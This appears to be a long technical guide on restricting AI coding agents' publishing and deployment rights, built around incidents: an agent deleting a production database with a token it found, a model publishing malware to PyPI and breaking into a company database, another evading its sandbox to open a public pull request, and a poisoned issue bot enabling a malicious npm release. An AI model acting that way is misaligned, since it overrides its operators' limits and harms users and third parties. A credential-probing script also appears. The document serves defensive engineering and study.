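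Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February after several attempts to reach the company. Cline removed the issue job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but somebody deleted the wrong one on npm. The exposed token didn't appear on the management page, which then showed no active tokens. The next day, Khan received an anonymous email whose sender claimed to have working credentials, and he passed it on. Cline replied that it had revoked everything. On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0.

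Rizwan presents the issue job as the intruder's entry point, which is plausible but unproven. Khan found failed nightly jobs from 31 January to 3 February that appear to have been caused by a poisoned cache, but he says it is unclear whether the intruder started with the issue job.

### How a release spreads

Cline 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in `package.json`. The publisher had raised the version number and added an install script that put OpenClaw, a separate open-source project, on the user's machine. According to Rizwan, the program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous version, so testing its behavior would have found nothing wrong.

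Install scripts run with the rights of whoever installs the package. On a developer's laptop they can read the developer's saved logins, and in a build job they can read whatever the job can. Rizwan says the release delivered no malicious code because OpenClaw is legitimate, but OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the package as malicious. OSV's label is more useful to a defender because the same install script could have installed anything.

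Ordinary demand for Cline was enough to spread the bad release. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes an estimate from the security company Socket that npm users download Cline about 90,000 times a week, or roughly 540 times an hour. The bad version was the newest one for about eight hours, so at that rate users would have downloaded it some 4,300 times. *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that StepSecurity, another security company, counted roughly 4,000 downloads. The number of affected machines is harder to know, because build jobs may download a package many times and security scanners download it too.

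StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after it appeared. At the average rate, there would have been about 125 downloads by then. Nearly all the downloads therefore came between the first detection and the correction.

Automatic updates install new releases without anyone requesting each one. A project that depends on harbour-dates might list it as `^2.3.0`, which permits npm to install any later version below 3.0.0. Many projects also keep a lockfile, a record of the exact versions in use, which holds the old version in place until the lockfile is updated. A bot often makes that update, and some companies let the bot merge it when the tests pass. If merging also deploys, a bad harbour-dates release can reach another company's live site without anyone there deciding to install it.

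Editor extensions can spread even faster, because editors often update them in the background. Khan notes that an extension has the user's full permissions and that Cline had recently celebrated 5 million installs. Rizwan says that Cline had replaced the tokens for both extension stores in time and that nobody published a bad extension. The incident would have been far larger if the token that remained valid had been for one of those stores.

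Withdrawing a version doesn't remove existing copies. Cline deprecated 2.3.0, but deprecation on npm only adds a warning, and anyone can still install the version by requesting its number. Even when a registry deletes a version, a company's package mirror may keep serving its own copy, because companies use mirrors partly to protect against outages and deletions. Container images and website bundles built during those hours contain the bad code until someone rebuilds them. Cline users also had to uninstall OpenClaw themselves, because updating Cline didn't remove it.

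### Tokens broader than their purpose

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that on 24 April 2026 an agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, found a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

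The agent found a Railway token in an unrelated file and used it to send one request deleting the volume that held the production database. Railway stored the volume's backups with it, so they disappeared from view too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

Crane writes that nothing in Railway's token page warned him that a token for domain names could delete data. He also says that Railway has no way to limit a token's rights. Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, disputes this and lists account, workspace and project tokens, and a sign-in method in which the user grants specific permissions. He concedes that the page didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it the broadest rights.

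Both accounts can be largely right. A project token can cover a single environment, so one limited to staging would have saved the production database. But Crane needed to manage the domains of live services, and he wanted a token that could change domain names and nothing else. The three kinds of token Abdelwahab describes differ in which projects they cover, and none, as he describes them, separates permission to change a domain from permission to delete a volume.

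The deletion was harder to undo because the agent used the API. Railway's dashboard waited 48 hours before permanently deleting a volume, while the API deleted it immediately. A maintainer who had tested deletion only in the dashboard would have marked it "reversible" in the inventory, which was wrong for deletions through the API.

Railway did recover the data, as Crane announced on 27 April (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters. Customers could hardly have planned on such a recovery. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee wrote in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that API deletions were immediate and permanent. In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer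 who had deleted data inside a database asked for the same kind of rescue. A reply said that the PocketOS case was different because the whole volume had been deleted. An inventory should therefore count only the backups that the company running the agent controls and has tried to restore.

Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, based on the conversation, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. According to Crane, the deletion happened even though both Cursor's instructions and the project's own rules forbade destructive actions. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) reports that he told critics PocketOS had also made a mistake by keeping a production key on a company computer.

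A fixed set of tools keeps an agent away from operations outside that set, but someone still has to check what the tools in it can do. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server and says its fixed set of tools makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue", which is too strong.

### Publishing without a publishing token

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5, which had no publishing rights, gained them by opening an account. The model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to find a piece of secret text on a practice machine. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside partner, was connected by mistake. A document in the exercise contained instructions for a made-up company's staff to install a Python package that didn't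 exist on PyPI. The model registered a PyPI account and published malware under the package's name.

Fifteen real machines then installed and ran the package. One of them leaked a security company's credentials, which the model used to get into that company's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. Anthropic found the run only when it reviewed old transcripts on 23 and 24 July 2026.

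In a longer assessment later that September, Anthropic reports that the model published three versions of the package. It also believes that all 15 systems were security scanners, which install new packages to examine them. If so, the package's reach is weak evidence of how many ordinary users would install something similar. But it shows that an unknown package can run on other companies' machines within an hour.

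The company also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the model seemed to believe that everything it reached was part of the exercise. In September it called the behaviour misaligned and described the model's reasoning as biased. It had shown the outputs from the run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of them likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled its evidence that way in about 1 per cent of its actions.

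In another of the September experiments, the researchers replayed parts of the run and inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. In a run with hundreds of tool calls, a rule in the opening prompt is much further back than that, so a company may not be able to rely on it. The inventory should therefore include operations that the instructions forbid.

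An OpenAI model disobeyed its instructions in a milder way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model for long tasks, staff saw failures that earlier tests had missed, paused access, and later restored part of it. Schmalbach's *An OpenAI Model Spent an Hour Finding a Sandbox Flaw* retells one of these failures. The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its result only to Slack, but the contest's repository told contributors to submit results as a GitHub pull request. The model got around a restriction in its sandbox and opened public pull request 287.

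The repository's instruction was ordinary advice to contributors, not something planted, and the model gave it more weight than OpenAI's own. The same thing could happen at harbour-dates if an old contributor guide said to publish a test version after every fix. Adding a search for such instructions to the inventory would take little effort.

### The four cases side by side

| | Cline | PocketOS | PyPI package | OpenAI pull request |
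|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right held | Publishing to npm | Full control of a Railway account | Publishing from a new PyPI account | Opening a public pull request |
| How it was obtained | Stolen token, probably through a shared cache | Token in an unrelated file | Registration with a throwaway email address | Through a flaw in the sandbox |
| Effect | About 4,000 downloads that installed unwanted software | Loss of the production database | Malware on 15 systems, entry to one company's database | Unapproved publication of a research result |
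| Time to discovery | 14 minutes, by an outside company | Ten minutes at most | About an hour for PyPI; Anthropic found it in a later review | During internal use |
| Reversibility | New version after eight hours; users had to clean up | Restored by Railway three days later | Package removed; the database access can't be undone | The request can be closed, but people may have read it |
| Missing control | Separation of the issue job from the release job | A narrow token and a delay on API deletions | A working network block | A sandbox limit that the model couldn't get round |
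| Whose account | Rizwan and Khan, who differ on the way in | Crane for the agent's task; Abdelwahab confirms the token and the request | Anthropic, which has released the transcript | OpenAI only |

The last two columns rest mainly on what one company has said about its own model. Outsiders can check part of Anthropic's account against the transcript, and METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate. The main facts of the Cline and PocketOS incidents are easier to trust because two parties with different interests describe the same events. But only Crane has described what the agent was doing before the deletion, and only Cline has reported its comparison of past releases with their source code.

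In each case, the time to discovery depended on how visible the effect was. Crane noticed a missing database within minutes, and companies monitor public registries. If an agent changed one line in a private service, the change might go unnoticed for months and would be unlikely to appear in a collection of publicised incidents. The four cases therefore show what can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

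### Two tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried to measure some of this behaviour in July 2026 with 122 cybersecurity test runs that had access to the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 this access, with the model's cyber safeguards off, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions. The AI Incident Database's record of the same tests also covers OpenAI's agents.

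Live access makes such a test realistic because the services and the people behind them are real. But the testers can't repeat a run exactly, since websites change, and they have to stop any run that might hurt someone. The number of runs also limits what they can rule out. If an action never occurs in n independent runs, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. For 122 runs, the limit is about 2.5 per cent, so an action the Institute never saw could still happen in up to about one run in 40 under the same conditions.

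The Institute also measured supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker alters software that the real target will install. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested in a simulation before its release, completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, although nobody had asked for one and the targets were outside the task's scope. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3 per cent. The Institute ran the simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests, switched off.

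The comparison between the models is more useful than either figure alone. Astra completed the attack more than four times as often as the other model in the same kind of test, which is a reason for a company to repeat its own checks when it changes models. The figures include only successful attacks, so the gap could reflect greater skill, a greater willingness to go out of scope, or both.

Neither test gives a rate for ordinary deployments. For an agent that acts without an attacker's help, the chance of harm in one run is roughly

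P(harm) = P(opportunity) × P(agent acts | opportunity) × P(controls fail | agent acts).

Both tests measured the middle term during security work with safeguards off. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes 29.2 per cent of its opportunities and the company's controls miss one attempt in ten. Harm then follows in about one run in 34,000 if one run in a thousand offers an opportunity, and in about one in 340 if one run in ten does. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from how often runs offer an opportunity, which neither test was designed to estimate.

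The middle term may also change outside a test. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the PyPI exercise and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, while two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems. An agent working on harbour-dates has less reason to think that npm is a simulation, so it might be more careful. It would also be able to publish from the start, while the model in the PyPI exercise spent most of its run trying to get that ability.

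The calculation also changes if there is an attacker, because a stranger who can file bug reports against harbour-dates can create an opportunity in every run that reads them, and can keep rewording the reports until one works.

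## Limiting deployment rights and requiring approval

Since a stranger can keep trying, the company should expect the harbour-dates agent to request a bad release eventually. Whether that release reaches npm depends on what the agent's credentials permit and on any check between the request and publication.

### Narrowing the credential

A service can limit a credential by operation, resource and environment. The token used in the PocketOS deletion had none of these limits. Abdelwahab says it was an account token, the broadest kind Railway offers.

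The harbour-dates agent needs its GitHub token only to push a branch and open a pull request in one repository. It needs its hosting token only to upload files, and the company can limit that token to a preview copy of the site.

npm used to treat uploading a release and making it public as one operation. In May 2026, as GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains, npm made it possible to separate them. With staged publishing, the finished archive waits in a queue, and the public can't install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication (2FA), such as a code from a phone. The documentation from npm gives each kind of credential different rights:

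| Credential | Stage a release | Publish directly |
|---|---|---|
| Login session | Yes | Only with 2FA |
| Access token | Yes | Only with 2FA |
| Access token that bypasses 2FA | Yes | Yes, if the package's settings allow it |
| Trusted publishing token | If the maintainer allows it | If the maintainer allows it |

Tokens that bypass 2FA are the most dangerous to lose because an unattended program can publish with them. According to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), npm aims to stop these tokens from publishing packages in January 2027. They will then only be able to read private packages and stage releases.

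Reading and releasing should have separate identities, even if one agent needs both. Podala Narasimha gives agents on Kubernetes read-only roles by default and excludes secrets from those roles, because a secret can give the agent wider rights than the role does. At Cline, the nightly release token could also publish production versions. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) recommends separate package names and tokens for nightly and production releases. If harbour-dates had nightly releases, they would need their own package name on npm.

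An agent that works for several people needs a further limit. Podala Narasimha suggests exchanging the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent. A tool server then allows only what both may do:

allowed = rights(user) ∩ rights(agent).

This would protect the salary list in the earlier example, but it wouldn't stop the doctored bug report.

### A 90-day token and a ten-minute one

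New npm tokens with write access expire after seven days by default and 90 days at most, according to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025). A trusted publishing token lasts only minutes. The table compares a 90-day token with a ten-minute one, assuming both can publish the harbour-dates package directly.

| Situation | 90-day token | Ten-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger finds it in last week's log | Probably still works | Expired |
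| The company deletes the wrong token after a leak | Works for up to 90 days | Expires anyway |
| Hostile code runs inside the release job | Publishes immediately | Publishes immediately |
| Hostile code returns with every nightly build | Uses the same token | Requests a new one each night |

The Cline incident shows the benefit of short-lived tokens. Somebody used a token eight days after Cline believed it had deleted it. A token with a ten-minute lifetime, or even npm's current default of seven days, would have expired by then.

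Expiry does much less against code that can request new tokens. Let L be a token's lifetime, and let A be how long the hostile code can keep requesting tokens. The attacker can then publish for up to

T = A + L.

A shorter L only reduces the time left after the company removes the code. If a poisoned cache restores the code every night, A continues until someone finds the cache. A single job can also give attackers enough time. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in six minutes (InfoQ, *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*, 2026).

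Until the end of July 2026, someone who stole a 2FA-bypass token could also use it to create more tokens or add a maintainer to the package, so the token's expiry date offered little protection. GitHub now requires a person to complete 2FA for these changes.

### Trusted publishing step by step

Trusted publishing replaces the stored npm token with a check on which build job is making the request. Optimism's *Stop rotating npm tokens, delete them* describes npm's side of the exchange, and Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) describes the similar process at PyPI. For harbour-dates, it works like this:

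1. A maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file may release the package. The maintainer can also name a GitHub environment, which is a label for a deployment target with its own access rules.
2. The release job asks GitHub for an identity token, which it can get only with the `id-token: write` permission. GitHub signs the token, which names the repository, workflow and environment.
3. The job sends the identity token to npm.
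4. npm checks that GitHub issued the token for use at npm and that its details match the maintainer's settings.
5. If they match, npm returns a publishing token that lasts for minutes and works only for harbour-dates.
6. The job uploads the release and discards the token.

PyPI's publishing tokens last at most 15 minutes, according to PyPI's *Security model and considerations*.

Since September 2026, a package on npm can have several trusted publishing configurations. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains that a request has to match only one of them. Suppose the package harbour-dates has one configuration that requires a protected environment and an older one, left over from a trial, that doesn't. A job outside the environment can still release through the older one, so maintainers need to delete configurations they no longer use. Each configuration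 allows staging by default, and GitHub recommends leaving direct publishing off.

### What the exchange proves

The exchange proves that a job from the named workflow in the named repository requested the release, but not that the code is safe. PyPI advises maintainers to treat a trusted publisher like an API token, because anyone who can control the workflow can publish. PyPI also attaches trusted publishers to projects, so removing a former colleague from a project leaves any publisher they registered in place.

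Attackers stole an npm trusted publishing credential from TanStack, although GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) had said at launch that such credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from SLSA, a project that maintains security levels for software builds, traces the attack to a workflow that ran strangers' code with the repository's own rights. That code altered a cache, the release job loaded it, and the attackers copied the identity token from the job's memory. They then published directly, bypassing the workflow's conditions for a release.

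The malicious packages carried valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a build service made a package. The record correctly named TanStack's repository and workflow, so a user who checked it would have learned only that the package came from the right build job.

SLSA says npm's provenance meets its second build level, which doesn't require builds to be isolated from one another. The third level requires that builds can't alter each other's caches and that a build's own code can't access the signing keys. SLSA argues that a platform at this level would have blocked the attack's route through the cache. This is plausible because the attack depended on a shared cache, but SLSA is assessing its own standard. Companies can reach the third level on GitHub by using a shared workflow that individual developers can't edit, but they then have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

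The following month, attackers released malicious Red Hat packages without poisoning a cache. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that they used a compromised maintainer account to push a counterfeit release workflow to short-lived branches. npm accepted the releases, and the protection on the main branch never applied. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted at least 32 packages with about 80,000 combined weekly downloads.

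For harbour-dates, the company can prevent the same thing by creating a GitHub environment that only the main branch can use and entering its name in npm's settings. A job on a side branch then can't get a matching identity token. Someone with administrator rights over the repository could still change the environment's rules, so this protection works only if the agent's account lacks those rights.

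### Preparing a release without publishing it

With trusted publishing, the company can delete the stored npm token and no longer needs the publishing server from the earlier setup. The agent writes the repair and opens a pull request. After a maintainer merges it, this workflow prepares the release without the agent:

```yaml
on:
  push:
    branches: [main]
permissions:
  contents: read
jobs:
  test:
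    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v4
      - run: npm ci
      - run: npm test
  pack:
    needs: test
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v4
      - run: npm pack --ignore-scripts
      - uses: actions/upload-artifact@v4
        with: {name: release, path: "*.tgz"}
  stage:
    needs: pack
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: npm-release
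    permissions:
      id-token: write
    steps:
      - uses: actions/download-artifact@v4
        with: {name: release}
      - run: npm stage publish ./*.tgz
```

The `test` job runs other people's code but can't request a publishing identity. The `pack` job starts on a fresh machine after the tests finish and installs no dependencies, so the hijacked test library can't alter the archive. `pack` can skip the dependencies because harbour-dates is plain JavaScript. A project that compiles its code would have to run its build tools in `pack` and trust them.

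Only the `stage` job can request the identity token, and it runs none of the project's code. PyPI recommends the same arrangement, with a publishing job that only fetches the finished files and uploads them. Staging requires npm 11.15.0 or later on the job's machine. A real workflow should also identify each action (a reusable step such as `actions/checkout`) by the hash of its contents, because the action's owner can move a label like `v4` to different code.

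None of the jobs restores a cache, so nothing the agent or an earlier job left in a cache can reach the release, though builds take longer. Snyk also advises against restoring caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials.

This workflow is safe only if the agent can't merge its own changes. The main branch should require approval from a maintainer, and a new push should cancel any earlier approval. The agent also needs its own GitHub account, because otherwise its work and the maintainer's look the same in the history. GitHub requires a separate permission to change workflow files, and the agent's token shouldn't have it.

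Old tokens can bypass all of these controls. Plate (2026), in *Supply chain attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, infers from the package's metadata that the intruder used a long-lived token to get around trusted publishing that Cline had already set up. Cline lists trusted publishing among the changes it made afterwards, so it may previously have allowed both tokens and trusted publishing. Either way, adding trusted publishing doesn't disable existing tokens. npm has a package setting that requires 2FA and disallows tokens, and the company should turn it on after the first successful staged release.

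### Making changes reversible

The agent can publish documentation to a preview environment, a copy of the site that the public doesn't use. After the maintainer checks the pages there, a separate job copies the same files to the live site. The job shouldn't rebuild them, because a second build could produce different files. The blank site described in the first section would have been obvious in a preview.

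A preview protects the live site only if none of the agent's credentials also give access to production, as the token in the PocketOS case did.

Some platforms offer a similar check for infrastructure. Railway can collect changes to a project, such as a new service or a removed database, and show the differences before applying them. The reviewer can discard individual changes.

For a risky version of the package, the company can first publish a prerelease numbered 2.4.0-beta.1. A project that depends on `^2.3.0` won't install it automatically, so only people who choose to try it are exposed to any mistake in it. This limits how many copies are downloaded, though the company still can't recall them.

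Delayed deletion gives people time to notice an accident. The service hides the data or takes it offline at once but keeps it for a fixed period so the owner can restore it. The delay has to apply to every way of deleting the data, including the API, and the agent's credential must not be able to shorten it. Delayed deletion doesn't protect against an agent that empties a database or overwrites its contents without deleting the volume that stores it.

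Backups under another account cover those cases. The agent's credential should have no rights there. A separate job in the backup account can copy the data using a read-only credential, so nothing in the production system can delete the copies. Restoring from a nightly backup can still lose a day's work, and someone has to practise doing it.

### A rule that holds whatever the agent requests

A server can enforce a rule that the agent's instructions can't, because the server checks each request itself. Suppose the company moves its documentation site to Kubernetes and lets an agent change how many copies run. Ordinary Kubernetes permissions can allow or forbid such changes, but they can't forbid only those that set the number to zero.

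Podala Narasimha uses an admission policy for this. The API server, which receives every request to change the cluster, evaluates the policy before it accepts a change. The main part, slightly adapted, looks like this:

```yaml
failurePolicy: Fail
matchConditions:
- name: only-agents
  expression: "request.userInfo.username.startsWith('system:serviceaccount:agents:')"
validations:
- message: "Deletion is reserved for maintainers."
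  expression: "request.operation != 'DELETE'"
- message: "At least one copy must keep running."
  expression: >-
    request.operation == 'DELETE' ||
    !has(object.spec.replicas) ||
    object.spec.replicas >= 1
```

Suppose the agent tries to clear an error by deleting the site's deployment, the object that tells Kubernetes what to run. The request has a valid token, and the account belongs to the `agents` group, so the API server applies the policy. The first validation fails because the operation is `DELETE`, and the server rejects the request. If the agent then requests zero copies, the second validation fails, but a request for three copies passes.

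The rule still applies if the agent bypasses its usual tools and calls the API directly, or if someone steals its token. `failurePolicy: Fail` makes the server reject a request when it can't evaluate the rule.

Podala Narasimha presents the policy as an illustration, so a company should test it on a spare cluster first. The second validation accepts a request that doesn't specify the number of copies. When a request changes only that number, Kubernetes can omit the number if it is zero, so the policy might allow a request that sets the number of copies to zero. A stricter version would require such requests to include the number.

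The policy also checks only accounts in the `agents` group. If a tool server makes the change under an account outside that group, the API server won't apply the rule unless the company adds that account. Because the policy covers only certain types of object, the agent's role must separately forbid deleting storage or the namespace that contains the site. An agent could still replace the site with a broken version without deleting anything.

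### What an approver has to see

Rules like these work for actions that are always wrong. Releasing harbour-dates is sometimes right, so a person has to look at the release itself. For an invented version 2.4.1, a useful approval request could look like this:

```text
Destination:  public npm registry, harbour-dates, tag "latest"
Archive:      harbour-dates-2.4.1.tgz, SHA-256 9f2c...
Built from:   commit 41ab..., pull request 212
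Changes since 2.4.0:
  src/leap.js     6 lines
  package.json    version number; new install script
```

If a release meant to fix a leap-year bug also adds an install script, the approver should stop it, because the fix doesn't need one. The bad Cline release changed only the version number and added an install script. An approver who saw only passing tests and the agent's own summary would have missed the script. Approvers should compare each new release with the last published archive, because the source code may not match what users received.

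As of version 12, npm's command-line program no longer runs install scripts unless the user allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). People with older versions remain exposed, and hostile code in a package's main files still runs when a program loads the package.

According to npm's *Staged publishing*, the approval page shows the package name, version, tag, publisher and checksum, and lets a maintainer download the archive. The maintainer or a trusted program should unpack the archive and compare it with the previous version.

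The approval must apply to one exact archive. Suppose a maintainer approves "version 2.4.1" and the release job then builds it again. The second build might include a newer dependency or a commit that the agent pushed in the meantime. A company that builds its own approval gate should record the archive's hash and publish a file only if

hash(file to publish) = hash(file approved).

The gate should also record the destination, since a harmless test version can cause trouble if it goes out under the `latest` tag.

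npm's staged publishing makes this connection because the maintainer approves an archive that is already in the queue. Nobody can change its tag without rejecting it and staging it again. GitHub's environments can also require approval, but the person approves the job before it runs, and the job could then produce something unexpected. Approving the command `npm publish` in an agent's chat window is weaker still, because the command doesn't show what is in the folder.

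The agent must not be able to approve its own request. npm requires 2FA for approval, and the short-lived tokens from trusted publishing can't approve anything. A maintainer could undo this protection by giving the agent a program that generates 2FA codes. GitHub has told users that any maintainer with publishing access can approve a release, including the one who started it. A company that wants a second person to check each release has to add that requirement on GitHub.

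npm also disables the approval button for new releases until its malware scan finishes. Staging doesn't protect a package that still allows direct publishing, and npm warns that adding staging does not by itself make an account more secure.

### How many requests a person can review

Reviewers become less careful when they receive repeated approval requests. If nearly all the requests are harmless, a reviewer who always clicks "approve" will almost always be right and will have little reason to keep reading them.

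The number of approvals can grow quickly even without an agent. Private DevOps' *Adopting npm stage publish in CI* gives the example of a project with 12 packages, which needs 12 approvals for each release. It suggests a script that asks for a 2FA code for each package in the queue, and estimates that typing all the codes would take about 15 seconds. The codes show that a maintainer was present, but the script doesn't require the maintainer to inspect the 12 archives, which would take much longer.

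npm is now introducing batches of up to 100 packages with a single 2FA challenge. That saves time for a maintainer who has already checked every archive, but it also allows a careless one to publish 100 packages at once. Each package in a batch succeeds or fails separately, and npm doesn't reverse the successful ones if another fails. A project whose packages depend on one another could end up with half of a release.

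Neither Private DevOps nor npm measures how often approvers miss a bad release, so these numbers show the workload but not the error rate. A company can easily estimate how long proper review would take. If an agent makes 40 requests a day and each needs three minutes, review takes two hours a day. If the log shows that one person answered all 40 in five minutes, the approvals provide very little protection.

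The company should reduce the number of approval requests before asking people to concentrate harder. The harbour-dates agent doesn't need permission to read a file or run a test in its sandbox, and a fixed rule can block actions the agent never needs. A maintainer then has perhaps two decisions to make for each repair: whether to merge the change and whether to approve the archive. If those become routine, it is better to combine several small repairs into a weekly release than to approve each one without reading it.

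### When automatic release is reasonable

Some teams will prefer to release without approval. They can argue that a tired approver adds delay without catching mistakes, while automatic tests check every change in the same way. Problems are also easier to diagnose when releases are small and frequent, and an important security fix doesn't have to wait until an approver is awake.

The argument is strongest when the company controls every copy and can restore the old version quickly. Its documentation site is a good example. If the site has r visits an hour, sends a fraction f of them to the new version and takes t hours to detect a fault and switch back, the number of affected visits is about

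r × f × t.

If a site gets 600 visits an hour, sends 5 per cent of them to the new version and takes ten minutes to recover, a bad deployment affects about five visits. Requiring approval to correct a spelling mistake would make little sense in that case.

The agent must not be able to change the tests, the monitoring or the job that restores the old version. Otherwise, it could make a failing release pass by editing the test. The publishing credential must also be inaccessible until the tests finish. In the TanStack attack, both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed, but only after the packages were public. SLSA recommends an alert whenever a failed run publishes something, which could have shortened the exposure by hours.

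Automatic release is much harder to justify for the npm package, because the company can't recall copies and the bad Cline release would have passed ordinary tests. Changes that delete data or send payments have the same problem. The company can publish the documentation automatically and still require a person to approve each version of harbour-dates.

### What Cline and Railway changed

Cline removed the job in which a model answered strangers' issues. Rizwan says any future automation of this kind will have read access but no shell. Cline also no longer uses caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials, which closes the route from the issue job to the release job even if someone makes a similar mistake again.

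Cline's npm releases now use only trusted publishing, with no long-lived tokens. The intruder got in with a token that the management page didn't show, so staff replacing a credential now have to test that the old one no longer works or match its fingerprint. When Rizwan wrote, Cline was still setting up a formal process for answering vulnerability reports and arranging outside audits.

These changes address the known attack route well. Rizwan's list doesn't include having a person approve each npm release, but npm's staged publishing, which allows this, became generally available only three months later. With trusted publishing alone, someone who took over the release workflow could still publish, as the TanStack attackers did. Cline should therefore limit its trusted publishing configuration to staging releases, if it hasn't already.

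Railway added a 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, matching the delay already in its dashboard. It confirmed the period when sungkhum asked on its forum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* Railway also delayed the deletion of a volume's backups, so they should no longer disappear from view along with the volume. An agent that repeated the PocketOS request today would still take the database offline, but the customer could restore it without waiting for Railway to find a disaster backup.

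The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion within two days. Crane would have noticed because his customers' bookings vanished, but an archive that a company opens once a month could be permanently deleted before anyone looked.

Crane also asked for tokens with narrower rights, according to PC Gamer. Abdelwahab promised only to review how the token page explains the existing choices. Clearer labels would help customers avoid account tokens, but Railway would still lack a token that can only change domain names. Until Railway offers one, a customer can keep the broad token outside the agent's sandbox, in a small tool server that accepts only domain changes.

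## Testing the setup and responding to a leak or an unintended release

The harbour-dates company now has a sandbox, a credential proxy, an egress allowlist and a queue for releases. A wrong setting in any of them can leave a gap without causing an error, so the company should test them together before relying on them. The simplest test is an ordinary run in which a script replaces the agent and tries what hostile code would try.

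### An acceptance test from inside the sandbox

The script should first look for credentials, and real malware shows where. In August 2026, attackers hid a credential stealer in keyv, a JavaScript caching library. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-11524*, it searched the metadata endpoints of AWS, Google and Azure, Kubernetes tokens, npm tokens and any text that looked like a private key. A short version of the same search looks like this:

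```bash
# Names of suspicious variables, never their values
compgen -e | grep -Ei 'token|secret|passw|key'

# Files where developers' tools keep logins
ls -d ~/.npmrc ~/.netrc ~/.git-credentials ~/.aws ~/.docker \
  /var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount 2>/dev/null

# Metadata endpoints; 000 means no answer
for a in 169.254.169.254 169.254.170.2; do
  curl -s -m 5 --noproxy '*' -o /dev/null -w "$a %{http_code}\n" "http://$a/"
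done
```

The script prints only names because its output goes into a log. It will probably list the variable that contains the GitHub placeholder, so another line should check that the value is the placeholder. Any reply from a metadata endpoint, even an error, is a failure, because the newer AWS endpoint refuses plain requests like this one even when the container can reach it.

The script then makes a series of calls, some of which must work:

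| Call from the sandbox | Required result | Likely fault if the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Push a throwaway branch to GitHub | Succeeds | The proxy isn't adding the token |
| Push again with a made-up token | Succeeds | The proxy lets a stranger's token through |
| Download a package from the mirror | Succeeds | The allowlist is too strict |
| Upload a package to the mirror | Fails | One run can change what another installs |
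| Contact a host that isn't on the allowlist | Fails | Nothing enforces the network policy |
| Send the placeholder to a test server | Arrives without the real token | The proxy adds the token for the wrong host |
| Push to the main branch | Fails | The agent can release by changing main |
| Publish to a test registry | Fails | The agent can release directly |

The test script should include calls that must succeed, to catch a broken network connection, and calls that must fail, to catch missing protection. It should also repeat the permitted push at the end, so that an outage partway through isn't mistaken for effective security.

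Several of these calls can give a false result. Reading harbour-dates from GitHub doesn't test the proxy, because the repository is public and GitHub requires a token to push to it but not to read it. Contacting a blocked host doesn't test the proxy either, because no request arrives. The company therefore needs its own test server, which the sandbox may contact during the test. It should use a dummy secret there, because a failed test would otherwise write the real one into the server's log. To test his proxy, Ghosh makes a local server the approved host for a secret and confirms that the real value arrives in the authorization header. He then puts the placeholder in a different header and confirms that the proxy blocks the request.

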